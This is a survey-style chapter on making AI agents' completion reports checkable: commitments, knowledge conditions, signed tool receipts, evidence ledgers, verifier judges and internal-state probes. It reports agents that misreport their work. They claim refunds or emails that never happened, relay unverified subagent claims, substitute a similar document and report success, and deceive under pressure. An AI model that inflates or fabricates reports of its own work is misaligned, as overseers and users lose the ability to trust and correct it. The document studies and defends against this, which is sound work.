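A2A's definition, like the plain-English rule in FIPA's Request protocol, depends on what happened, so the bank's records could show that a status is wrong. Unlike A2A, though, FIPA had a formal language for stating which action was done. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes how A2A and MCP use ordinary web technology and descriptions that a language model interprets instead of formal definitions. It calls the resulting tool semantics "non-verifiable".

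### The report on order 1182 as commitments

The shop could make the report easier to challenge by recording it as a set of social commitments. "Refund issued and customer emailed" contains at least four claims, because "issued" is ambiguous. For each claim, the debtor is whoever is accountable for the agent, and the creditor is the employee. The deadlines below are examples.

| Content, as of noon on Monday | Required evidence | Deadline for a challenge | Outcome |
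|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asked for the refund | The logged call, with order number and amount | 30 days after the report | Kept |
| The payment service accepted the request | The service's reply | 30 days after the report | Kept |
| The customer had the money | Confirmation from the bank | 30 days after the bank's decision | Broken |
| The agent had emailed the customer | The logged call and the mail server's record | 30 days after the report | Broken |

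The deadline for challenging the third claim runs from the bank's decision because a short period starting with the report could end before anyone had evidence. The evidence also has to last until the deadline. An MCP server may delete a task after its stated lifetime, so the shop should save its own copy. If nobody challenges a claim in time, the shop can close the case, but the claim may still be false.

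### "Reviewed", "tested" and "fixed"

Refunds are fairly easy to check because a bank either pays or does not. Coding agents often use words with no such clear test, such as "reviewed". Smyth and colleagues used a lenient standard, under which an agent that has seen only line 1 of a file passes, even if the planted defect is on line 20. They also measured how many lines each agent read, and found runs in which the agent touched every file without reading every line. Some of the reports they accepted would be false under a stricter meaning of "reviewed".

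A developer can replace such words with narrower claims:

| Word | Claim that software can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed" | These lines of these files appeared in tool results | Whether the agent noticed the problems in them |
| "Tested" | This command ran after the last edit and reported no failures | Whether the tests cover the change |
| "Fixed" | This test failed before the edit and passes after it | Whether the fault remains in other cases |

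"Fixed" is the hardest word to translate into a commitment, because it covers every situation in which the fault might appear. No finite transcript can show that the fault is gone from all of them, although one counterexample can show that it isn't. The agent can commit to the result of a particular test, and the user then has to decide how much weight to give that result.

A fixed schema of claim types would make this routine. For actions, the types could be "requested", "accepted", "confirmed", "not attempted" and "unknown", each with required fields such as the tool call's identifier. An agent could send the completed form over A2A as structured data. The schema needs "not attempted" and "unknown" because Guo and colleagues found that agents hid more failures when the required format had no place to report them.

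A schema makes false claims easier to find, but the model can still write "confirmed" when it has confirmed nothing, or contradict the form in its prose. It is probably safest for the harness to fill in the fields it can and generate the user's summary from the form.

### What the agent knows after "queued"

Wooldridge's condition, that an agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ, can determine which claim types an agent may use. Applying it requires defining the agent's local state, and for an LLM agent the transcript is a natural choice. The model's weights are the same whether or not the bank has paid the refund, so the model can learn about the refund only through text.

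Let τ be the transcript when the agent writes its report, and let W(τ) be the set of possible situations in which the transcript would be exactly τ. Then

K_τ φ holds if and only if φ is true in every situation in W(τ).

After the answer "queued", W(τ) includes at least the three situations in this table:

| Claim | Bank has paid, status out of date | Bank still deciding | Bank has rejected | May the agent report it? |
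|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I requested the refund" | True | True | True | Yes |
| "The customer has the money" | True | False | False | No |
| "The bank rejected the refund" | False | False | True | No |
| "I have not emailed the customer" | True | True | True | Yes |

The agent may report that it requested the refund and that it doesn't know whether the customer has the money. It may not report that the request was rejected, because that would also be a guess. The last row assumes that the transcript is complete and that the agent had no other way to send email.

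This use of the condition is much easier than Wooldridge's original one, because checking one report against one transcript requires no proof about the model. A shop can make this check with a list of the strongest claim the agent may make for each response from the payment service.

Most of the difficulty now lies in writing that list. If the list allows for errors by the payment service, the agent does not know that a payment has settled even when the service returns "settled". The payment provider could resolve this by committing to what each of its answers guarantees. If the provider then sent "settled" in error, the agent's report would still be false, but the provider would be answerable for the mistake.

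Condensed transcripts complicate the choice of local state. Suppose the harness shortens a long conversation to a summary that changes "queued" to "refund done", and the model now sees only the summary. If summaries sometimes contain errors, W(τ) still includes situations in which the refund hasn't been paid, so the agent doesn't know that it went through. Before the agent reports, the harness should give it the original tool result or have it query the payment service again.

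Under this condition, an agent also counts as knowing everything its transcript implies. The condition can therefore identify claims made without evidence, but it cannot show that the agent used the evidence it had.

### Who answers for a false report

A commitment is of little use if the debtor no longer exists when the creditor returns. On order 1182, the session ends on Monday and the bank rejects the refund on Wednesday. A new session with the same model has no memory of the report unless the harness supplies it, and the model instance has no money with which to compensate anyone. There are two better candidates:

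- **The operator** runs the harness. It chose the tools, keeps the log and can still make the refund on Wednesday.
- **The developer** trained the model. It can reduce false reports for every customer at once, but it doesn't have the shop's records and probably has never heard of order 1182.

The operator is the better debtor for an individual report. The developer could make a different commitment to the operator, such as to keep the rate of false completion reports on an agreed test below a limit. A single false report would break the operator's commitment but not the developer's. How the law divides liability between them is a separate matter.

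The A2A Protocol can help a client find a remote agent's operator. Each remote agent publishes an Agent Card describing itself, which may name the organisation behind it and carry a digital signature. Both are optional, so a client that wants a debtor it can find should require both. The signature covers only the card, so it does not prove who set the status of a particular task.

If the shop runs the harness itself, the employee and the debtor belong to the same business, so the shop's commitment to the customer matters most. The record should still include the session identifier so that an investigator can find the right transcript.

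Penalties can deter an operator as they would any other business, but a fine has no effect on a model session that has ended, so the model has to be corrected instead of punished. The operator can restrict the agent's tools, switch to another model or require a person to approve refunds. A developer can also use the case in training, but the model may then learn to avoid only the false claims that checks catch. Jones and Artikis's comparison of a false assertion to a faulty indicator fits the model quite well, and Singh's commitments fit the operator.

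*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats being answerable and keeping appropriate logs as norms that belong to accountability itself, while norms for choosing sanctions and remedies depend more on the application. It argues that agents in open systems might need a shared vocabulary for all of these. It also suggests that language models could help people debate a case and choose a remedy, but warns that they would have to hallucinate less. The remedy for order 1182 needs little debate. The shop should pay the customer another way, send the email and correct the record.

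### Claims passed on from subagents

Suppose the main agent on order 1182 asks a subagent to email the customer, and the subagent replies "Customer emailed" without having sent anything. If the main agent repeats this to the employee as fact, it creates a new commitment with the same content. The subagent's error may explain the false report, but the employee received the claim from the main agent and can hold that agent's operator responsible for it.

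The knowledge condition gives a similar result. If the main agent's transcript contains only the subagent's reply, it is consistent with no email having been sent. The main agent therefore knows, and may pass on, only that the subagent *reported* sending one. Before it can report that the email was sent, it has to check the subagent's tool results or the outgoing mail. The operator can also check by pooling both transcripts.

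Internal reports and preliminary measurements at Anthropic suggested that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to a review published in the model's July 2026 system card. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, write the review by comparing a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include subagents in future analysis.

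The card gives no rate, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The admission is itself a relayed claim, since a model summarised internal records that outsiders cannot read. The phrase "broadly reasonable" commits Anthropic to somewhat less than a direct assertion would. But the finding is credible because Anthropic had those records and chose to publish a criticism of its own product.

Models differ in how often they use subagents. When Smyth and colleagues left the choice to the agent, Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 reviews and Fable 5 in 44. Opus 5 appears not to use them unless asked. OverclaimBench scores only the final report, so it does not distinguish false claims that began with a subagent from those the main agent made up.

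### Whether the older formalisms fit

Some researchers doubt that rules from the older literature suit agents that run on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit norms of classic multi-agent systems, which software could read and verify, with the norms of LLM agents, which come from training and from instructions such as "communicate politely" and are rarely written in formal logic. This is a strong objection to any design that relies on the agent to reason correctly about its commitments. It matters less if ordinary software keeps the list of commitments and the agent only supplies claims, although someone still has to translate the agent's prose into those claims.

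Work by the researchers who developed commitments only partly fits LLM agents. *Azorus*, by Chopra, Baldoni, Christie and Singh, places commitments on top of protocols for BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An LLM agent has no such components for a programmer to connect to a commitment. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a paper on communication between personal multi-agent systems, cites *Azorus* and Singh's social semantics alongside a newer commitment protocol for LLM agents, so researchers working on LLM agents have begun to take up the idea.

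Kang and Diponegoro describe IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as drawing on the older FIPA ACL, with typed messages such as *propose*, *accept* and *reject*. They found that it partly supports challenge and response, but only as negotiation between two parties. An employee who wants to dispute the report "Refund issued" needs a message that demands evidence, and *reject*, as a negotiating move, would be a poor substitute.

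*Langshaw* (2026), a protocol language from Singh, Christie and Chopra, looks more promising for completion reports. It builds on "sayso", roughly the authority to set a particular piece of information. On order 1182, a designer could give the payment service sayso over whether the customer has been paid, the mail server sayso over whether an email went out, and the agent sayso only over its own requests. Software could enforce this without any information about the model's beliefs, and would treat "Refund issued" from the agent as a comment that doesn't change the official status.

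## Receipts, evidence ledgers and independent checks, 2026

If a shop treats a payment service's answer as final on whether a refund went through, it needs a record of that answer that the language model cannot alter. One such record is a tool receipt, a short account of a tool call and its result, signed by the harness that runs the call. Other software later compares the agent's report with the receipt.

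### How a tool receipt works

Basu built a system called NabaOS around receipts. It works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts from the output (such as "status: queued") and a hash of both the input and the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes.
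3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key and stores it.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
5. The model writes its answer and adds a list of its factual claims. For each claim it gives a type and the receipt it relies on.
6. Software checks each claim against its receipt, and the user sees the answer with a trust label.

The signature is

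HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key).

HMAC is a standard way to compute a code from a text and a secret key, so a model without the key cannot produce the right code for a receipt it invents. The formula as printed leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, so changing the number would not invalidate the signature, although Basu writes that it would. If the harness has kept the original output, which the output hash protects, a checker could still catch the change by comparing the number with that output.

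The claim types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified sources of knowledge. A claim may repeat a tool's output, infer something from it, draw a comparison, cite an outside source, report that a search found nothing, or have no evidence. These types describe the grounds for a claim, whereas KQML and FIPA ACL labelled what a message does. Each type has its own check. For example, if an agent claims that "no earlier refund exists", the software checks that the search returned nothing.

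Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

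NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught only 45% of the errors and took three to five seconds longer. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%, and the two figures should match because each type of error appeared equally often.

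Real errors may be harder to catch than the planted ones in the test, where invented tool calls came with nonexistent identifiers that a simple lookup can expose. An agent that writes "Customer emailed" may cite no receipt at all. Models also left out the list of claims in roughly 8% to 15% of responses. NabaOS treats these responses as entirely ungrounded, even if some of their claims are true.

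### What a valid receipt proves about order 1182

Suppose the harness issued a receipt for the refund call on order 1182, and the shop trusts its own harness.

| Question | Does the receipt settle it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the refund tool? | Yes | The harness signed a record of the call |
| Did it request the right amount? | Yes, if the shop kept the request | The input hash matches only that exact request |
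| Did the payment service answer "queued"? | Yes | The facts and the output hash record the answer |
| Did the customer get the money? | No | The bank decided two days later |
| Is "Refund issued" a fair summary? | No | The receipt contains the answer, not what it means |

The email has no receipt. NabaOS issues exactly one receipt per tool call, so the agent did not call the email tool through this harness.

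NabaOS treats "Refund issued" differently depending on how the model labels it. If the model presents it as the tool's output, the software can compare "issued" with "queued" and flag the difference. If the model labels it an inference, the software checks only that the premise exists. The receipt contains "queued", so the claim passes. The employee would at least learn that the agent was inferring, but not that the inference was bad.

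Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a computation ran correctly without revealing its secret inputs or making the checker repeat it. Applied to a language model, such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular text. According to Basu, one system needs minutes per query and another is thousands of times slower than running the model. A shop that suspected its supplier of substituting a cheaper model could use such a proof to check. The proof would not show whether the refund for order 1182 was issued, because a model can correctly compute the sentence "Refund issued" when no money has moved.

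### Records that the operator cannot forge

HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can verify a NabaOS receipt can also forge one. This is acceptable when the shop is checking its own agent. If another company runs the agent and holds the key, the shop has to trust that company not to forge receipts.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt. Figuera notes that the idea is very old, since witnesses put their own seals on Mesopotamian contracts around 3000 BCE. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent carries an access token containing the shop's public encryption key. The payment service handles the call, encrypts a receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs the receipt with its own key and adds it to a public log. Nobody can change a logged entry without leaving evidence. The shop later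 searches the log for its token's fingerprint, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A Sello receipt records a call's status as "success", "error" or "denied", and includes the service's full answer only as a hash. For order 1182 the status would presumably be "success", since the service accepted the request. As with "completed" in MCP, a careless reader could take this to mean that the customer had been paid. The shop can find out that the answer was "queued" only if it has the original text, which it can check against the hash, or if the service puts the word in an optional field.

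Sello also cannot prove that the shop has every receipt. The log might return ten entries when there are twenty, and the ten would still pass every check. If the mail server does not take part, the lack of an email receipt proves nothing. A service could also sign a false receipt to help the operator. The biggest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

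Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, avoid that obstacle with "Web Proofs", which work with existing services. A notary vouches that a particular server sent the data in an encrypted web connection. The agent's operator can then show the payment service's response to an outsider while hiding passwords and other secrets. For public data such as market prices, they suggest routing the call through a program on trusted hardware, which adds less overhead. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. They used both methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each decision.

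| Proposal | Who vouches for the record | Whom the shop still has to trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | The harness | Whoever runs the harness | About 12 milliseconds per response |
| Figuera | The called service | The service | About 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call, plus the time to update the log |
| Grigor and colleagues | A notary or trusted hardware | The notary or hardware maker, and the service | Usually less than three times the cost of a direct call |

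Venkatraman and Singh suggested in 1999 that an authority might ask for certified logs, and Fornara and Colombetti's notifier was also a trusted source of facts. The newer proposals specify who signs each event and how an outsider can verify it, with overhead low enough for routine use. None of them can prove that a payment was made if the record shows only that it was queued. Grigor and colleagues explicitly assume that outside services behave as specified, so if the payment service returned "paid" by mistake, the notary would still certify that response.

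### Ledgers that tie claims to evidence

An agent can cite an authentic record that does not support its claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, therefore distinguishes sources the agent has cited from sources someone has judged to support the claim. A long session may contain hundreds of records, so a reviewer also needs help finding the relevant ones.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a session into a graph that a reviewer can follow from a claim back to its evidence. Ordinary software copies records from the transcript to form the bottom layer. A language model then groups these records into units of work, groups the units into phases such as "inspect" or "validate", and adds labelled links between them. For example, the links might show that a command *produces* a file, that a test checks the file, and that the test result *supports* the final claim.

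In one of two case studies, a coding agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked up how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final report mentioned only one passing test run. The graph separated the two stages, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour.

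On order 1182, the graph should contain no link supporting "Customer emailed", so the gap would be easy to spot. But the model that builds the graph could draw a *supports* link from "queued" to "Refund issued", repeating the agent's mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these links can be wrong and call the graph an audit aid, not a source of truth. Reviewers can open the original records with one click. The paper's case studies show what a reviewer can do with the graph, but not whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

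Judging whether evidence supports a claim is difficult even when someone has already found the evidence. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested an agent on 2,335 factual claims from three fact-checking collections. The agent chose the right relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with missing, mixed or contradictory evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported claims. If the rates were similar for completion reports, a reviewer would spend a lot of time on reports that the evidence supported.

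#### Tracking evidence and apparent belief together

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied agents that search the web for an answer that must meet several conditions at once. Their Epistemic Ledger has two entries for each condition. One records whether the search results satisfy it, refute it or leave it unknown. The other records whether the agent's reasoning text affirms it, denies it or does not address it. Comparing the entries reveals four patterns, which also fit order 1182:

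| Pattern | Meaning | Example for order 1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The agent affirms something without evidence | It takes "queued" to mean that the customer has the money |
| Overlooked refutation | The agent does not register contrary evidence | It reads "rejected" and still reports a refund |
| Stagnation | The agent keeps searching without learning anything, then stops | It queries the same status page repeatedly and ends its turn |
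| Premature exit | The agent never addresses a condition | It finishes without considering the email |

Ko and colleagues tested several agents on 215 questions. The most accurate, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% correctly, but 52.1% of all its answers lacked sufficient evidence for at least one condition. These included 19% of answers that were correct anyway. Wooldridge's knowledge condition would also have ruled out such answers, but Ko and colleagues add a way to count them. A language model fills in the ledger, and human checkers agreed with 93% of its judgements about which answers lacked evidence.

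Ko and colleagues then showed agents the ledger's evidence entries during the task. With one large model, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and the share of answers without sufficient evidence fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, that share barely changed, from 52.1% to 51.4%. Making the large model search for longer reduced unsupported answers almost as much, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. The ledger seems to have helped mainly by steering the agent away from candidate answers that could not be right.

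### Holding a claim until evidence arrives

Software can also stop a claim from taking effect until evidence supports it. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that must remember earlier events, such as which container hides a green cube. One model, the writer, processes short stretches of video and proposes lines of text for a shared memory. A second model reads that memory and chooses the robot's next instruction. Without checks, the writer sometimes recorded an action as complete based on when such actions usually finished rather than on what the video showed.

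Gamma therefore sorts claims into three types: an event happened, a step is finished, or an object is at a certain location. Software compares each claim with the video frames and with the output of a program that detects objects. It then returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Effect | Robot example | Equivalent for order 1182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | The claim takes effect | The button disappears under the gripper, which confirms a press | "I requested the refund" |
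| Defer | Nothing happens yet, and the software checks again later | The button is still visible in every frame | "Refund issued", while the bank is deciding |
| Correct | The software substitutes the value that fits the evidence | It replaces an object's coordinates with those of the nearest matching object | A wrong amount, when the log has the right one |
| Reject | The software discards the claim | The writer reports a clockwise stroke, but the ink curves the other way | "Customer emailed", with no email call in a complete log |

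On sixteen memory tasks, robots using Gamma succeeded in 66.0% of attempts. The same robot controller succeeded in 44.5% with the best earlier memory module, and in 84.1% with instructions from a planner that had access to the correct steps. These figures measure the whole system, so they do not show how much the four verdicts contributed.

Earlier run-time monitors could already return "unknown", and Micalizio and Torasso's monitor left outcomes pending until later evidence settled them. Gamma adds a gate between a language model's claim and anything that depends on it. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar record for robots, in which "the gripper is holding the mug" stays pending until it is confirmed by both how wide the gripper is open and a view of the lifted mug.

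*StructAgent* (2026) applies the idea to office software by checking an agent's claim to have finished before accepting it. One agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. When it said it had finished, an auditor found only eight of the cities and kept the task open until all 21 were there.

It is harder to keep a refund task open until there is evidence of completion than it is to keep a spreadsheet task open. If the evidence never comes, Gamma's robot reaches its step limit and the attempt counts as a failure. A shop issuing refunds would need a process that keeps checking for evidence after the agent's session has ended, and a deadline after which a person takes over.

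### Ten announced fixes, checked again

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, examined claims that had already taken effect. They studied AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents, where a coordinator account announces fixes to the platform's code. They found ten claims in 179 announcements that a specific file contained a specific fix.

| Check | Claims that passed |
|---|---|
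| The file changed at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| The expected code is in the named file | 6 of 10 |
| The expected code is somewhere in the searched directories | 8 of 10 |
| The announcement gives enough detail for someone else to check it | 8 of 10 |

Lei and Lei conclude that four of the ten claims (40%) failed verification. They report that in two of these cases, the code was in a different file from the one named. In another, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory that the search did not cover. They could not reproduce the fourth failure, and they list the expected code as present in the file that the announcement named. Some version of the expected code therefore turned up for all ten claims, so the results are better evidence that announcements give wrong locations than that agents invent fixes.

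The file-date check is also questionable, because an honest announcement of a finished fix should normally come after the file changed. A file repaired on Monday and left alone would fail this check if the announcement came on Tuesday.

Ten claims are too few to support a general rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% pass rate runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei ran both the agents and the checks. They disclose that the human author operates the coordinator account, so a language model may not have written these announcements unaided. They also inspected the code without running it, so a safeguard they found in the right file might not work.

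### What each kind of check can miss

Claims about what an agent did (*process*) need different evidence from claims about the result (*outcome*). For order 1182, "I called the refund tool" is a process claim and "the customer has the money" is an outcome claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores the two separately on 100 personal-assistant sessions, with 411 process requirements and 2,175 outcome requirements.

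| Method | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag | Result for order 1182 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Who did the work, and any work that leaves no trace | A true claim checked too early | Shows that the refund failed, but only after the bank decides |
| Transcript or receipt check | Wrong answers from tools, later events and actions outside the harness | An effect that came about some other way | Shows "queued" and no email call |
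| Language model as judge | Confident false claims, and facts missing from what it reads | A true claim whose evidence someone cut out | May accept "queued" as "issued" |

End-state checks can be wrong even when the state is easy to access. The tests in *StructAgent* include cases where querying a file directly found evidence that a screenshot didn't show, and others where the screenshot showed that the query's match was outdated.

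Transcript checks assume that the agent wrote the report. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed runs and found an exception. In 26 of 58 runs from one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so the model was not at fault for those answers.

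Language models are the most flexible judges but also the least reliable, as Advani's tests suggest. Judging is easier for them when software establishes the facts first, as in OverclaimBench. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models break a run into claims, propose checks and review the evidence, but only ordinary code can issue a passing verdict. A check that crashes or is unavailable doesn't count as evidence for the claim. The reliability of the code's verdict still depends on the quality of the checks that the models propose.

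#### Judges that share the worker's evidence

Checking an agent's answer adds little if the check relies on the same faulty source as the agent. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of agents that answer financial questions, tests this by changing a number in a passage before the agent reads it. One check approves an answer if its figure appears in the passage the agent received, so an agent that copies the wrong number passes. The second check compares the answer with the original passage and can catch the error. In practice, a checker rarely has a copy known to be correct, so the paper treats the second check as an upper limit on what independent evidence could achieve.

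For order 1182, a judge that reads the same outdated status page as the agent only repeats the agent's work. To check that work, it would need an independent source, such as the bank's record.

Agents often fail to use evidence that is already in the transcript. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that evidence against the error had appeared before the failure in 72% of them. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. A language model annotated the runs, so these figures are less certain than those from the text scan.

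In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A receipt would have confirmed that it had sent a message, but a judge would have had to compare the recipient with the instructions to find the mistake.

#### Judgements from shortened transcripts

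A judge may also receive less evidence than the agent had. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven language models full transcripts to judge. For each correct verdict, they then showed the same model the same run with some details hidden. Replacing several operations with a single summary action lost 31.0% of the correct verdicts, hiding a subagent's work lost 30.9%, and replacing part of the earlier history with a marker lost 20.3%.

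"Lost" includes cases in which the judge gave no usable verdict. Judges that answered directly were more likely to switch to a wrong verdict, while those that had to identify their evidence first were more likely to decline to decide. For a refund, declining is better than a wrong verdict because the shop can then send the case to a person. Restoring the hidden records corrected 85.5% of the failures and spoiled only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct.

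Venkatraman and Singh's method also depended on how complete an observer's record was. Sheshanarayana and Goli measure how missing parts of the record affect language models. Their results suggest that a harness that condenses long conversations should keep the full transcript for the judge, even after shortening the agent's copy.

### Cost, privacy and actions that leave no trace

For most shops, signing records will take much less work than judging what they mean. A Sello receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte, and Figuera estimates that checking 100,000 of them takes about 32 seconds of computing. When NabaOS has no receipts, for instance because another company's agent did the work, it has to fetch web pages again or repeat calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. A person takes far longer to read through an evidence graph. It therefore makes sense for software to compare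 every report with the tool calls and query the payment service again after the bank's deadline, leaving only the disputed wording to a model or a person.

Better evidence often means storing more personal data. Kim and colleagues' system copies the whole transcript, which for a customer-service agent could include names, addresses and complaints. Receipts reduce this problem by storing hashes, but short answers can be guessed. If the payment service's whole answer is one of three words, anyone with the hash can hash each word and see which matches. Sello encrypts the hashes, but its public log still shows which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token, so an observer could count how often an agent used a payment service without reading the receipts. A mail server could let someone check the email on order 1182 by disclosing its recipient and time but not its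 text.

Some reported actions change nothing that software can query. A camera may capture a robot's work, and a phone company may have a record of a call, but no outside system changes when an agent "carefully considers" a complaint or "double-checks" a total. A receipt can show that a document entered the model's context, but not that the model used it.

Planted defects like those in OverclaimBench can sometimes help show whether an agent read the relevant lines. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context, and 1.8% when they had not. An agent that reports a defect has almost certainly seen those lines, but one that misses it may have read them and overlooked the problem. The test also covers only the places where someone planted a defect.

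## Reading the model's own beliefs, 2025 to 2026

FIPA's belief condition on *inform* failed as a standard because outsiders could not see into the sender's program and nobody could tell which part of a program was a belief. A developer who runs a language model can at least inspect every number the model computes while it writes "Refund issued". Several research groups have searched those numbers for signs that a report is false, and developers have begun to do this too. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experiments with methods for examining the model's internal workings as part of its alignment assessment.

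### How a probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for that token. In Qwen3-14B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the list has 5,120 numbers.

A linear probe turns such a list into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

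p = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. To find the weights, a researcher gives a training program many hidden states labelled, say, "false report" or "true report". The probe picks up whatever separates the two groups, which may or may not be a belief.

### MCAIR's alarm

Xu and colleagues built MCAIR to detect unfaithful reports, which claim completion without support from the record. They ran three open-weight models on impossible tasks adapted from Guo and colleagues, and on similar tasks the agents could complete. Each task came with three prompts. One told the agent not to give up, one was neutral, and one demanded honesty about failures. Because the researchers knew which tasks were impossible, the annotators only had to read the final answers.

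| Outcome | Runs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Possible task, completed and reported as completed | 1,431 | Faithful |
| Impossible task, failure disclosed | 839 | Faithful |
| Impossible task, reported as completed | 940 | Unfaithful |

For each run, the probe receives three lists from the same layer, joined end to end:

z = [h₁ ; h_recent ; h_T].

Here h₁ comes from the first step, before the agent has done anything. The middle part, h_recent, is an average over the last two or three steps before the report, with later steps weighted more heavily. The last part, h_T, comes from just before the model writes its report. The probe therefore predicts whether the report will be unfaithful without using the report's text.

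On tasks held out from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, while the best language-model judge reached 0.83 to 0.84. The probes caught 83% to 88% of unfaithful reports, and 73% to 78% of their alarms were correct. Scoring a hidden state takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a judge takes one to three seconds.

These scores probably overstate how well the probes detect dishonesty. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, and most of the faithful ones came from possible tasks. Based on the counts in the table, a detector that recognised impossible tasks perfectly but could only guess whether the agent would admit failure would score about 0.82. The probes score higher than that, but much of their success could come from detecting that the task had gone wrong.

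Some of the signal cannot be a belief about finished work. When Xu and colleagues removed h₁, which is taken before the agent starts, the AUC for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.92 to 0.87. This part of the signal may reflect the kind of task that tends to end in a false report.

The probes worked well on new prompts, with an AUC around 0.9 or higher in nearly every test. New kinds of task were harder. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained without PDF-reading tasks still scored 0.90 on them, but one trained without web-retrieval tasks scored 0.50 on those, no better than chance. With up to 36 labelled web examples added to its training data, the second probe scored 0.84. Xu and colleagues did not test a probe on a model it was not trained for, and they say each model needs its own. A shop would therefore have to label a set of refund reports before using a probe, and repeat the work whenever it changed models.

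### From alarm to correction

MCAIR also computes a risk score at every step while the agent works. If the score exceeds 0.5, the harness interrupts the task and asks the agent to audit its own record, checking whether it obtained the file, whether a tool failed, and whether it used a substitute source. The harness can interrupt up to three times per task, with up to two rounds of auditing each time. If the risk is still high after the agent writes its final answer, the agent can revise the answer up to twice.

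| Model | Prompt | Unfaithful without MCAIR | Unfaithful with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B-it | Be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average drop of 40.6 percentage points is large, but every task in this experiment was impossible, so the results do not show how often a false alarm would make an agent deny work it had done. Xu and colleagues also did not test sending the audit request to every agent regardless of its risk score. On impossible tasks, that might have worked just as well, and it would not have required access to hidden states.

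In individual runs, the alarm and the correction failed separately. One agent had to download the proceedings of a physics conference dated 2033. After several audits it truthfully reported that it could not get the document and had saved no summary, but its risk score was still 0.77. Another agent replaced a missing document about the Human Genome Project with one that had a similar title and reported success. The score correctly stayed high through both revisions, but the agent never corrected its report. If the alarm persists after the last revision, the harness should pass the case to a person.

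An audit would have a good chance of exposing the email claim on order 1182, because the record contains no call to the email tool. It would help with the refund claim only if the model understood what "queued" meant on a second reading.

### A probe on a second model

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task put the agent under pressure, such as a limit on searches or a notice that threatened its future use. A language-model judge compared the agents' reports with the record. It found deceptive reports in none of the 472 judged runs by Claude Opus 5 and in 24.8% of the judged runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

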